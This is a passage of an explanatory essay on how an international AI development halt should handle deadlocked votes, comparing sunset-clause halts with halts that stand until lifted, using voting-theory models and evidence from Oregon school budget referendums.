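# Default outcomes when votes fail: AI halts that expire versus AI halts that stand until lifted

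## Halts, votes and default outcomes

An international halt on AI development is an agreed stop or cap on training or developing AI systems above a set level. The governments running it need a rule for what happens when they vote on whether to keep it and neither side wins.

Suppose a council of 15 governments is in charge of an AI halt. No member has a veto, and any proposal needs 10 votes to pass. When the council meets to decide whether the halt should continue, eight members want to continue it and seven want to end it, so neither side has enough votes. A company with a data centre ready still needs to know by the next morning whether it may start a large training run. The council's rules must therefore already specify whether the halt ends or stays in force when neither side gets 10 votes.

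The threshold is the number of votes a proposal needs, here 10 of 15. A deadlock is a split like this one, in which neither continuing nor ending the halt has enough votes to pass. The default outcome is what happens when no proposal wins enough votes. Economists and political scientists also call it the reversion point or the status quo. The term "status quo" can be confusing because in ordinary speech it means whatever holds on the day of the vote, and the default outcome may be quite different.

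Drafters can choose between an expiring halt and a standing halt. An expiring halt has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless members extend it for another term in a renewal vote before then. A standing halt has no end date and continues until members pass a lifting vote to end or relax it. The two designs can produce opposite results when a council splits eight to seven in favor of keeping a halt and either vote needs more than eight members to pass. An expiring halt would end although most members wanted to keep it, while a standing halt would continue. A standing halt can also go against the majority, since it would continue even if eight members wanted to end it.

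### Every voting rule has a default

If drafters don't specify a default, one will still apply. For treaties, much of it comes from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke (2026) applies to a possible AI halt in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Under Article 54, a treaty can end as its own text provides or "at any time by consent of all the parties". Under Article 56, if the text has no provision on ending or leaving, a party may not leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Governments that signed a halt without a provision for ending it would therefore have a standing halt that takes every member's consent to lift, which few drafters would choose deliberately. Article 62 offers a narrow way out when circumstances change fundamentally in a way nobody foresaw. Finke thinks the most likely case is a country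 outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members have.

A rule that sets the number of votes but not what happens when the vote fails may be worse than no rule. Suppose the text says that every three years the council "shall decide by 10 votes whether the halt continues". A government that wants to end the halt will read this to mean that continuing it takes 10 votes, while a government that wants to keep it will read this to mean that ending it takes 10 votes. Both readings are reasonable. Members would start arguing over them on the day of the deadlock, when each already knows which reading it prefers.

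The default also affects votes that pass. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked this out for local spending referendums. In their model, an official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. Residents can only approve or reject the proposal. If they reject it, the law sets the spending, perhaps at zero or at last year's amount. Voters compare the proposal only with that fallback, so if rejection would close the school, they will approve a budget well above the one they would have chosen. As long as the fallback is below what the middle voter wants, lowering it never reduces the largest budget the official can get approved, and often increases it.

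Oregon later changed the fallback in its school elections. Before 1987 it was often zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 a "safety net" kept it at no less than the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the change sharply limited the officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

A renewal vote on an expiring halt works the same way. Members who fear a lapse will accept renewal terms they dislike, and whoever drafts the terms knows this. Under a standing halt, the members keenest to resume are under pressure instead, and may settle for a slight relaxation because the alternative is none.

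*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), however, models a legislature in which the initial default does not affect the final outcome. One agenda setter makes a series of proposals, fitting each to whatever the previous vote left in place, and ends up with the outcome it likes best. This result requires a single member to control the agenda throughout and to have a wide range of possible policies to propose. The United States and China each seem unlikely to join a council whose agenda the other controlled, so the default probably keeps most of its importance for an AI halt.

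### Why an AI halt would come to a vote

Most of the thinking so far concerns limits on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. Compute is convenient to limit because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors may be able to find and count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) addresses superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would restrict some research as well as compute, because better algorithms let a developer get a stronger model out of the same compute. A halt could in principle also cover deployment, the use of models that already exist, but Scher and colleagues would leave today's safe applications alone, and Finke expects systems at least as powerful as today's to stay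 in use.

If a halt caps compute but doesn't restrict research, better algorithms let developers train stronger models each year under the same cap. The halt therefore weakens even if the council never votes.

Drafters could avoid a vote by writing in a condition that ends the halt automatically, most obviously that AI has become safe to develop further. Finke objects that conditions that capture this accurately are generally hard to verify, so an easily verified one would tend to miss what matters. Companies with money at stake would also work to satisfy the letter of the condition regardless of its intent, and opponents of AI could work just as hard to keep the halt in place after the danger had passed. Finke reviewed a set of arms control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none that lists particular criteria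 for ending the whole treaty. A panel of experts could decide instead, but governments may well disagree with the panel about which risks count, and that prospect would make them less willing to sign.

That leaves the decision at least partly to the members. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has pointed to the same gap. In June 2026, it argued that a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced laboratories, and rules on what would trigger or lift it and who would oversee it (The Irish Times, 2026).

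Proposals differ on how many governments would vote. Scher and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China, because these two lead in AI, and would keep it small so that it could change the rules quickly. Finke assumes a larger group, the members of NATO plus China. The number of members affects the risk of deadlock, since any disagreement on a council of two would leave it deadlocked.

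A council voting on a halt can make two mistakes. It can resume development too early, before anyone knows how to keep the next systems under control, or it can keep the halt in place after the danger has passed or when it was never as large as members feared. Scher and colleagues focus on the first mistake. They write that many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and they think even that figure would justify a halt lasting decades if necessary. They list forgone benefits and losses to industry and financial markets among the drawbacks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes benefits that the second mistake might delay. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, though he also calls building it too fast reckless. Both the 10 percent and the five to ten years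 are guesses, and council members would have to vote on similar guesses that differ from one member to another.

The two mistakes also differ in how far a later vote can repair them. A council that has stopped for too long can end the halt at its next meeting, though it cannot recover the lost time or the lives of people who died of something that faster progress might have cured. If it resumes too early, it may find that the new models already run on machines all over the world, and in the worst case that Scher and colleagues consider, there is no later vote. This is probably a strong reason to fear early resumption more, but it depends on the halt binding everyone who matters. If a country outside the halt keeps building, a halt that lasts too long may give that country a lead that no council vote can reverse, an argument Amodei makes about authoritarian states.

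As of December 2026, no international halt is in force. Five years of negotiations on AI safety had brought no progress by November, according to *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant. The American government is not pressing for a halt either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of a September gathering at the White House as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". So far there are only proposals and some pauses by single companies. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported one pause at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. A company that pauses by its own decision can resume the same way, so a voting threshold and a default outcome are needed only once several parties bind one another.

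### The case for each design

Members will agree to a halt based on the evidence available at the time. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they suggest a cautious cap. That is sensible at the start, but members should review the cap later. An expiring halt forces them to, because those who want to continue it must make their case before the expiry date. Without that date, a halt can become permanent even after the reasons for it are gone. Ending it may be nobody's priority, inspectors whose jobs depend on it are unlikely to be the first to call for its end, and a few members who gain from it may block the vote.

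An end date may also make a halt easier to agree on. Under a standing halt, the terms members sign today become the default at every later vote, and members know this when they bargain. In *Dynamics of Policymaking*, Buisseret and Bernhardt model bargaining under such a rule and find that the side making the proposals sometimes moves policy less than it could because it considers who will hold power later. A government that fears being stuck might simply refuse to sign, or insist on a cap so high that it stops very little. The real alternative to a strict expiring halt might then be a weak standing one.

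However, an expiring halt can end without anyone deciding that it should. If two members fall out over trade, or a government collapses the week before the renewal vote, training can resume although no one has shown, or perhaps even argued, that it is safe. Members who want to resume need only withhold their votes. A standing halt guards against this because governments that want to take the risk must first persuade others to accept it. If resuming too early is the mistake that can't be undone, it seems right that they should have to do the persuading. Finke also worries that, with a fixed end date, developers who are confident that renewal will fail can spend the halt preparing to scale up as soon as it lapses, and anyone who wants to influence the governments knows which vote to target.

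An expiring halt will be easy to renew if the danger is plain, as its defenders can point out, but members who agree get what they want under either design. The default decides the outcome when they disagree, and for now they probably would. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the risks and remedies, and expects that such a survey would currently find many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

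Standing halts have a different weakness, which is that members may disobey a halt that is still in force. Finke assumes that members could not physically stop one another from training large models, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If seven of 15 governments want the halt lifted, concern for their reputations will restrain them less each year. They might cheat, or they might leave if the treaty has a withdrawal clause. Finke would allow withdrawal only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice. On those terms, a standing halt that survived a deadlocked vote in January could lose all seven members by the end of May if each could cite extraordinary circumstances.

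## How the default and the voting threshold together decide the result

The eight-to-seven split ends an expiring halt but leaves a standing one in force, because neither side has the 10 votes it needs. How often the two designs give different results depends on the threshold. Suppose first that every member votes either to continue the halt or to end it.

An expiring halt that needs k of n votes to renew ends if at least n − k + 1 members oppose it, because fewer than k supporters are then left. A standing halt that n − k + 1 votes can lift ends under the same condition, so the two rules are equivalent. On a council of 15, for example, an expiring halt that needs 10 votes to renew and a standing halt that 6 votes can lift give the same result for every possible split.

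The effect of a voting threshold depends on the default. In a 15-member body that needs 10 votes to act, a halt that expires unless renewed survives only with 10 or more supporters. A halt that stands until lifted survives with six or more, because at most nine members are left to vote for ending it. With six to nine supporters, neither side has 10 votes, so the default decides whether the halt continues.

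| Votes needed to pass, of 15 | Supporters an expiring halt needs | Supporters a standing halt needs | Deadlock range (supporters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | none |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| 12 | 12 | 4 | 4 to 11 |
| 15 | 15 | 1 | 1 to 14 |

Each vote added to the threshold adds two splits to the range in which the default decides the result. Raising the threshold from 10 votes to 12 makes a standing halt more secure, but it makes an expiring halt easier to lose, because renewing it then takes 12 votes.

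Under simple majority, the default doesn't affect the result when the council has an odd number of members and all of them vote. Under unanimity, it decides the result whenever members disagree. A single state can end an expiring halt by refusing to renew it, or prolong a standing halt by refusing to lift it. The power to prolong is called the reverse veto, and the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council hold it over sanctions with no end date. On the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, a majority and unanimity both require two votes, so the United States and China would each have a reverse veto over a standing halt.

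Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, put both designs into a single formula, in which the halt continues if the number of supporters minus the number of opponents is at least a fixed margin, m. For the expiring halt with a threshold of 10, m is 5 (10 supporters against five opponents). For the standing halt, m is −3 (six supporters against nine opponents). Drafters could pick any value in between. Whatever they pick, on a council of 15 the number of members needed to stop the halt and the number needed to continue it add up to 16, so making one easier makes the other harder.

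Goodin and List also prove that no voting rule can treat both options alike, produce an answer whenever one side has more votes, and let a minority block a decision. Any two of these are possible together. Simple majority doesn't let a minority block a decision, and a supermajority with a default favours one option. A supermajority with no default treats both options alike but often produces no answer, which leaves a company not knowing whether it may start a training run. A council that wants a supermajority and needs an answer must therefore favour one option, and Goodin and List argue that it needs a reason for doing so, as criminal courts have for presuming innocence.

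People may not notice when a voting rule favours a halt. *Submajority Rules* (Vermeule 2005) discusses rules that let a minority change the status quo, such as the clause in the US Constitution under which a fifth of the legislators present can force a roll-call vote. Few governments would sign a treaty that let six members impose an AI halt on the other nine. Yet if everyone votes, requiring six votes to continue a halt is the same as requiring ten votes to lift it, which sounds like ordinary caution.

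### Members who don't vote

When all 15 members of a body vote, an expiring halt that needs 10 votes to renew gives the same result as a standing halt that six votes can end. The results can differ when some members abstain. Suppose nine members vote to continue the halt, four vote to end it and two abstain. The expiring halt lapses because it is one vote short of renewal, while the standing halt stays in force because only four members voted to lift it.

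*Absolute Voting Rules* (Vermeule, 2005) distinguishes thresholds set as a share of all members from thresholds set as a share of those who vote. When the threshold is a share of all members, an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against the proposal. Abstentions and absences therefore favour the default, which is expiry in a vote to renew a halt and continuation in a vote to lift one.

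In *Lewis v. University of Pittsburgh*, five of the eight available judges on a US appeals court voted for the full court to hear the case. They needed six votes, because the court had ten judges and its rules required a majority of all of them. Absences can also make the default matter under simple majority. If seven members of the 15-member AI council want to continue a halt, six want to end it and two are absent, neither side has the eight votes it needs, so the default decides.

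Drafters could count only the members who vote. With two abstentions, two-thirds of the remaining 13 rounds up to nine, so the nine supporters would be enough to renew the halt. Vermeule shows that the choice of whom to count can matter more than the size of the majority required. In a body of 100 where 40 vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain, a proposal just passes if it needs two-thirds of the votes cast, but fails if it needs a bare majority of all members.

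Counting only the votes cast lets a minority wait until its opponents are away and then vote, a tactic the philosopher Jeremy Bentham called "intentional surprise". If a 15-member AI council could act with eight members present, and two-thirds of those voting could lift a standing halt, six members could end a halt that the other nine wanted to keep. Governments would presumably make sure to attend such a vote, but a boycott or a dispute over who represents a country could still leave some seats empty. For a decision that can't be undone, a threshold based on all members looks safer.

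Abstaining also lets a government influence the result without admitting it. Vermeule describes how a member can help defeat a proposal by staying away and then blame other business. Bentham thought this shameful, but Vermeule thinks it can sometimes be useful, such as when the member would otherwise have to answer to a narrow interest group. The default determines which governments benefit. Under an expiring halt, a government that wants its companies to resume can let the halt expire by missing a meeting. Under a standing halt, a government that fears advanced AI but doesn't want to anger its companies can keep the halt in place the same way.

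A vote that never takes place also leaves the default in force. Whoever sets the council's calendar can end an expiring halt by not scheduling the renewal vote, or extend a standing halt by not scheduling a vote to lift it. Under a threshold of 10, it takes six members to block a proposal, but a chair who controls the agenda could do it alone. A treaty should therefore give members the right to a vote by a certain date if they ask for one.

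### How the default changes the terms on offer

So far the council has had two options. In practice, members could also vote to relax a halt partway, and then the default affects what they agree to as well as whether they agree. Romer and Rosenthal modelled this for budgets, and their model also applies to a halt if the options lie along a line.

On a scale from 0 (a full halt) to 10 (no limits), the proposer prefers 9. The pivotal member, whose vote a proposal needs to pass, prefers 3, which means strict limits with room for some training. The pivotal member can only vote yes or no, and votes yes if the proposal is at least as close to 3 as the default is.

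Under a standing full halt, a failed vote leaves the policy at 0, three points from the pivotal member's ideal of 3. Anything up to 6 is at least as good for that member, so the proposer offers 6 and gets it. Under an expiring full halt, a failed vote leaves the policy at 10, seven points from the ideal. The proposer can ask for 9, and the pivotal member accepts because 9 is six points away.

The results look different if the proposer wants a full halt instead.

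| Default | Result if the proposer wants 9 | Result if the proposer wants 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full halt) | 6 | 0 |
| 3 (what the pivotal member wants) | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 (no limits) | 9 | 0 |

With a default of 10, the proposer gets exactly what it wants in both cases, because a lapse would be so bad for the pivotal member that almost any offer is an improvement. An expiring halt therefore helps whoever writes the proposal, but doesn't reliably help the members who want to resume. The proposer has little leverage when the default is close to what the pivotal member wants.

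Romer and Rosenthal similarly warned that sunset laws could strengthen the agencies that run federal programmes. In the 1970s the US Congress was considering bills to make these programmes come up for reauthorisation at least every five years, in the hope of cutting waste. If Congress is unwilling to let a programme's budget fall to zero, an agency that controls the proposal can use the threat of zero to win a larger budget. In that case, a default above zero would control spending better.

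The result also depends on the voting threshold, which determines which member is pivotal. If the 15 members are ranked from most to least cautious, relaxing a standing full halt by 10 votes requires the consent of the sixth, since only five can vote no. Renewing an expiring halt by 10 votes requires the consent of the tenth. If the sixth wants 2 and the tenth wants 5, a proposer who wants 9 gets 4 under the standing halt and 9 under the expiring one. Under simple majority, the eighth member is pivotal in both cases.

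Romer and Rosenthal's model simplifies by assuming a single vote, a proposer who knows what every voter wants, and no rival proposals. On an AI council, a member offered 9 could propose 4 instead, and if the rules let members vote on both, the original proposer's advantage would shrink. The best evidence on how much of that advantage survives in practice comes from schools.

### The test in Oregon's schools

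Before 1987, the amount an Oregon school district could raise after a lost vote was based on its 1916 spending and rose by 6 percent a year, so it varied widely between districts. Superintendents in the 1970s could not change the 1916 spending, which made Oregon a good place to test the model.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes in 1971. They estimated how much a typical household would want to spend, given its income, its share of the school tax and the number of children, and found that the default helped explain budgets even after accounting for these factors. They also estimated that a district needed a default of about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials in districts just below that level, where voters had to choose between the proposal and closed schools, proposed budgets 14.3 percent higher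 than officials in districts just above it.

The votes were also close, as we would expect if officials ask for about as much as voters will accept. The average yes vote on a first proposal was around 53 percent. Voters in 69 districts approved the first proposal, and those in the other 42 approved one on the second, third or fourth try. The threat of closure was real, since some districts that failed to pass a budget had closed their schools for months.

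Ladha and colleagues also found that voters behaved as if state aid to their schools didn't exist. The aid averaged $229 per student, and nearly all voters would have seen that their schools could stay open without a yes vote if they had taken it into account. So officials benefited because voters thought the default was worse than it was. Members of an AI council could make the same mistake, since nobody knows how dangerous a lapse would be. Those who overestimate the danger would accept harsher renewal terms than they need to.

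Comparing districts can mislead, because those with a low default may differ from others in ways that a statistical model misses. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found that spending in Oregon districts that voted between 1981 and 1986 depended on the decisions of school boards and administrators as well as on the middle voter, but they also compared districts. Evidence from the 1987 rule change is more convincing because the change altered the default itself. Voters approved the safety net in May of that year, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. Nineteen districts had fallen back on it after losing votes that August, and another 18 did so after votes on 15 September, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform* (1987) reported. Corcoran and colleagues measured a drop in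 officials' leverage over the next few years, as the model predicts.

The effect is stronger in some places than in others. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992), a study of school budget votes in 544 New York districts, found that officials in large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximisers, while those in small districts proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted. A council of 15 governments whose diplomats talk every week may be more like a small district, but the United States or China could probably make a take-it-or-leave-it offer that few other members would dare to refuse.

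### A rule for choosing the default

For a given threshold, the two designs give different results only when the council is deadlocked. Drafters choosing between them therefore need only ask whether wrongly ending a halt or wrongly continuing one would do more harm in a deadlock.

Let q be the probability that resuming is unsafe, given that the vote has ended in deadlock. Let C_L be the cost of a wrong lapse, meaning that the halt ends when resuming is unsafe. Let C_P be the cost of a wrong continuation, meaning that the halt goes on until the next vote although resuming would have been safe. If the halt lapses, the expected cost is q·C_L. If it continues, the expected cost is (1 − q)·C_P. A standing halt is the better choice when

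q·C_L > (1 − q)·C_P

Suppose a wrong lapse does 50 units of harm (C_L) and a wrong continuation does 5 (C_P), and let q be the probability that a lapse would be wrong. If q is 0.2, the expected harm is 10 from a lapse and 4 from continuation, so the halt should stand. If q is 0.05, the expected harm is 2.5 from a lapse and 4.75 from continuation, so the halt should expire. The two are equal when q is C_P / (C_L + C_P), here 5/55, or about 9 percent.

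Most of the argument would be over the values of C_L and C_P. Someone who thinks a wrong lapse could end in human extinction might put C_L at 5,000 instead of 50, and then a standing halt is better whenever q is above 0.1%. Some governments will distrust a calculation that favours a standing halt almost regardless of the evidence. C_P would also be far higher than 5 if a country outside the halt were catching up, or if the next vote were likely to deadlock too, adding many more years of waiting.

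The value of q is even harder to determine, because it depends on what people can infer about the danger from a deadlock. Goodin and List use a model by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, in which each voter judges independently and is more likely to be right than wrong. List explains in *What is special about the proportion?* that the strength of the evidence in this model depends on the margin between the two sides, not on the proportion of votes. A deadlock has a small margin by definition, so it should change people's estimates only a little.

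Suppose that members put the chance that resuming is unsafe at 0.2 before the vote, and that each has a 60 percent chance of judging correctly. Each vote for the halt then multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, and each vote against it divides them by 1.5. After all 15 members vote, q would be 0.46 if nine support the halt, 0.27 if eight do, 0.14 if seven do, and 0.07 if six do.

With costs of 50 and 5, the halt should therefore continue if it has seven or more supporters and end if it has six. A standing halt that nine votes can lift does this. With a threshold of 10, a standing halt gives the wrong result in one of the four cases and an expiring halt in three. *Are qualified majority rules special?*, an essay on groups whose members share a goal but judge differently, derives the best threshold in a similar way, from the initial lean towards the status quo, the members' ability and the size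 of the group.

Governments aren't independent judges, though. They read the same reports and follow their allies, so nine votes may reflect only three or four separate opinions. They also vote in their own interests. A country with a leading AI company may want to resume whatever the danger, and a country that is far behind may favor a halt because it holds back the leaders. So a real deadlock is probably even weaker evidence about the danger than Condorcet's model implies.

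If all 15 members supported the halt when they signed it, a deadlock means that at least six have since changed their position. They may have seen evidence that resuming is safe, in which case q should fall. They may also have new governments, or companies that are losing money. Drafters can't know in advance which reason will apply, so they have to choose the default using roughly the danger they estimate when they sign. If they put the chance well above 9 percent and the losses at roughly 50 to 5, a standing halt is the better choice.

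### Bargaining over the default before anyone signs

The cost rule assumes that governments will join whichever halt the drafters design. But governments can make the same calculation, and one that fears being stuck under a standing halt may demand looser terms or stay out. On this view, the choice of default achieves little, because members will negotiate other terms that undo its effects, or there will be no halt at all.

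One reply is that governments don't know which side they will be on. Some constitutional theorists argue that people writing rules for the distant future have to be fair, because they can't tell whom the rules will favour. Vermeule points out that others have challenged this argument in both theory and practice. It seems half true for AI. The United States and China know that they lead today, so they know which countries a halt restrains most. But nobody knows what the safety evidence will show in ten years or who will be in government then, and a state that dislikes a standing halt now might be glad of it later.

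Oregon's experience suggests another reply, which is that governments may bargain hard over a default at the start and still be unable to foresee the situations in which it will matter. A default tied to spending in 1916 was still helping to set the state's school budgets in 1971, when hardly anyone who had agreed to it could still have been in charge. Oregonians did renegotiate, but slowly. Education Week (1989) reported that even after the safety net of 1987, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had to put a levy on the ballot every year, and that supporters of a further measure to give them permanent, up-to-date tax bases called its chances "iffy".

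Bargaining might also improve the default. If the members who fear being stuck with a full halt insist on a looser one, the standing halt might begin at 2 on the scale from 0 to 10. If the pivotal member wants 3 and the proposer wants 9, the council would later relax it to 4. With a strict halt that expires, the default would be 10 and the council would end up at 9. Even a government that wanted the strictest possible limits should then prefer the weak standing halt.

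Refusal to join is the more serious part of the objection, and the calculation should include it. With q at 0.2 and losses of 50 and 5, a standing halt saves 6 units more than an expiring one in each deadlock. If the chance of a deadlock is 30 percent, the average saving is 1.8 units. If either halt is otherwise worth 20 units, a standing halt is worth 21.8 and an expiring halt 20, but only if governments sign. If drafters have a 50 percent chance of getting an expiring halt and a 45 percent chance of getting a standing one, the expiring halt is slightly better, at 10.0 units against 9.8. If the chance of getting a standing halt is at least 46 percent and the chance of getting an expiring one is still 50 percent, the standing halt is better.

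## What repeated votes and deadlines do to a halt

Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. A halt that long would need to get through many votes, so how often members vote can matter as much as what happens when a vote fails. Members who know a vote is coming will also behave differently in the years before it.

### The odds of lasting 20 years

Suppose members want a halt to last 20 years and give it two-year terms. They have to renew it nine times, every two years from year 2 to year 18. If each renewal has a 90 percent chance of passing and the votes are independent, the halt lasts the full 20 years with probability 0.9^9, or about 39 percent. Five-year terms need only three renewals, which raises the probability to about 73 percent.

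A standing halt needs no renewals, but its opponents can keep trying to lift it. If they bring a lifting vote every year and each vote has a 5 percent chance of passing, the halt lasts 20 years with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. That is slightly lower than the chance for the expiring halt with two-year terms, even though each lifting vote is likely to fail. If the rules allowed a lifting vote only every four years, opponents would get five attempts and the halt would have a 77 percent chance of lasting 20 years.

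Votes by the same governments are unlikely to be independent, though. At the extreme, every government votes the same way each time, so a halt that passes its first renewal passes all the others, and its chance of lasting is 90 percent whatever the length of the term. A more plausible case is a council that is equally likely to be firm or wavering. If a firm council has a 98 percent chance of renewing the halt at each vote and a wavering one has an 82 percent chance, the first renewal still has a 90 percent chance overall, but the chance of nine in a row rises from 39 to 50 percent. Each renewal also makes it more likely that the council is firm, so after eight renewals the ninth has a 95 percent chance.

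The table compares independent votes with this mixed case. Its last column shows the drawback of longer terms, the average time members would wait for the next renewal vote if the danger passed partway through a term.

| Length of term | Renewals in 20 years | Chance of lasting, independent votes | Chance of lasting, firm or wavering council | Average wait for a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 19 | 14% | 35% | 6 months |
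| 2 years | 9 | 39% | 50% | 1 year |
| 5 years | 3 | 73% | 75% | 2.5 years |
| 10 years | 1 | 90% | 90% | 5 years |

The same correction raises a standing halt's chance of surviving. Suppose the council is equally likely to be firm, with a 1 percent chance of lifting the halt at each vote, or wavering, with a 9 percent chance. The halt then has a 48 percent chance of surviving 20 votes, compared with 36 percent if the chance of lifting it were 5 percent at every vote. But governments change over 20 years, and the United States would hold five presidential elections in that time, so a council that starts out firm may not stay firm.

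All these figures assume that the expiring halt has a 10 percent chance of losing any single vote and the standing halt a 5 percent chance. In practice, that chance depends partly on the threshold and the default. Suppose that each of 15 members independently has a 70 percent chance of supporting the halt at any vote, and that every proposal needs 10 votes. A renewal then passes 72 percent of the time, while a lifting vote passes only 0.4 percent of the time. The expiring halt has a 38 percent chance of surviving three renewals, and the standing halt has a 93 percent chance of surviving 20 lifting votes. If the members instead vote as five blocs of three, those chances fall to 15 and 54 percent. Frequent lifting votes can therefore make a standing halt likely to end, but only if each has a real chance of passing. When the same members vote on both designs, the default probably matters more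 than how often they vote.

### Bargaining as the date approaches

Suppose that renewing an expiring halt takes 10 votes and that exactly 10 of the 15 members support it. A year before the expiry date, disagreement has no immediate effect because the halt stays in force anyway. As the date gets closer, the supporters can all see that the halt will end if any one of them drops out. One of them, perhaps the one that cares least about the halt, announces that its parliament has doubts, then raises a separate matter such as tariffs or a loan. With a week to go, the other nine will probably give it what it wants rather than let the halt lapse. The halt continues on the same terms, and the concession appears in some other agreement. At the next renewal, another of the 10 can do the same. Texas legislators bargained this way in 2017, when several state agencies were due to expire.

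This works only if the others believe the threat. A government that fears a lapse would lose by carrying it out, and the others know that. The threat is more believable from a government that hardly minds whether the halt continues, or that can point to a hostile parliament at home. It may also be believable from a government that wants to look tough before the next renewal. So the members that care least about the halt are in the best position to demand concessions in return for their votes.

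The margin of support also matters, because if 13 members support renewal, four of them would have to hold out together to block it. Under unanimity, any one of the 15 could block it. On the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China could each demand concessions at every renewal. Two-year terms would give each of them nine chances to do so in 20 years.

Under a standing halt, the members who want to resume have to find the votes, so the members who want to keep the halt gain the power to demand concessions. If lifting it takes ten votes and nine members are in favor, any of the other six can ask for something in return for the tenth. A member with a reverse veto can block the lifting alone and ask for something in return for its consent. A standing halt also has no deadline at which the losses from disagreement suddenly jump. Companies that can't train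 lose a little more each month, and the bargaining may go on for years without a crisis.

Vote trading can sometimes save a halt that would otherwise lapse. If renewal needs ten votes and has nine, the nine supporters may be able to win the tenth with a trade concession. But they have to do this at every renewal, and other governments that see the concession may start to voice doubts so they can get one too.

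### When today's cap becomes the next default

If a council relaxes a standing halt from 0 to 4 on the scale from 0 to 10, 4 becomes the new default, and tightening the halt again takes 10 votes. Economists call a default that carries over from one vote to the next an endogenous status quo. An expiring halt does not work this way, because a failed renewal always leads to no limits.

Dziuda and Loeper (2016), in *Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo*, found that carrying over the last policy as the default makes people disagree more often than their interests conflict. In the basic model, two players choose between two policies in every period. For an AI council, these could be halting and resuming. Changing circumstances shift both players' preferences from one period to the next, but one player always leans further towards resuming. The policy changes only if both agree.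 Otherwise, the last policy continues and becomes the default for the next period.

Suppose new evidence makes a temporary halt better for both players. The player who is keener to resume may still vote against it, because ending the halt later would take the other's consent. If the evidence then shows that resuming is safe, the more cautious player may still refuse, because reinstating the halt would also take the other's consent. Each player accepts a worse outcome now to get a better default in later votes. Because each expects the other to do this, both expect more deadlocks, which gives each even more reason to protect a default they favor.

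The effect can be large. Dziuda and Loeper's 2011 draft gives an example of two players who value the next period 95 percent as much as the present one. On average, one clearly prefers a particular policy and the other leans very slightly toward the same one. If they voted only on their current preferences, they would disagree 34 percent of the time, but they vote differently 77 percent of the time. If players are patient enough, they may never agree on any change, and the published paper finds that this can happen even between players with very similar preferences.

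The draft also suggests that a halt that is easy to start but hard to end may rarely be used. In a numerical example with three members, a simple majority can adopt one policy, but only a unanimous vote can abandon it. Suppose that policy is a halt. If a simple majority could both impose and lift it, it would be in force 31 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity to lift it would raise this to 45 percent if members voted only on what they wanted at the moment. When they look ahead, the halt is in force only 0.04 percent of the time. The middle member usually prefers no halt, and won't vote for one even when the evidence favours it, because the most cautious member could then block its end. This fits the worry that governments would refuse to sign a standing halt, although the example depends on a middle member who leans against halting.

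Dziuda and Loeper propose a default that doesn't depend on the last vote, such as an automatic sunset clause can provide. Players then have no reason to vote strategically, and with the right fixed default they do better overall than when the default carries over. A default that carries over can do better when circumstances vary widely and each lasts a long time, because it can adapt, though in the draft's examples the advantage is small. Simple majority also removes the reason to vote strategically, because the same member is pivotal in both directions. Raising the threshold from 10 votes to 12 makes the problem worse, because the pivotal members are then the fourth and twelfth most cautious instead of the sixth and tenth, so they disagree more often and defend the default harder.

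This is a good argument for expiring measures in general, but a weaker one for an expiring AI halt. It favours a fixed default, which could be a full halt instead of no limits. If every relaxation expired and the full halt returned, that would also break the link between votes. The model also assumes that today's policy has no effect on what players want later. That is reasonable for a minimum wage, but not for a lapse that lets companies release models nobody can recall.

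Members also have to believe that a temporary measure will end. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017), a summary of this research, notes that legislators might respond better to economic shocks if they could credibly commit to short-term solutions. After four renewals, a halt may look permanent to governments that want to resume, and they would then resist any tightening as if it were permanent too.

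### When a carried-over default helps

Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) view carried-over defaults more favourably in *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending*. They compare two kinds of US government programme. Congress must approve discretionary spending, such as most military spending, every year, while mandatory spending, such as Medicare, continues until Congress changes it.

In their model, two parties divide a fixed budget each year between a public good that both value and payments to each party. One party proposes a division, and the other accepts or rejects it. The right to propose passes between them at random. After a rejection, neither party receives a payment. Under the discretionary rule, spending on the public good also falls to zero, while under the mandatory rule it stays at last year's level.

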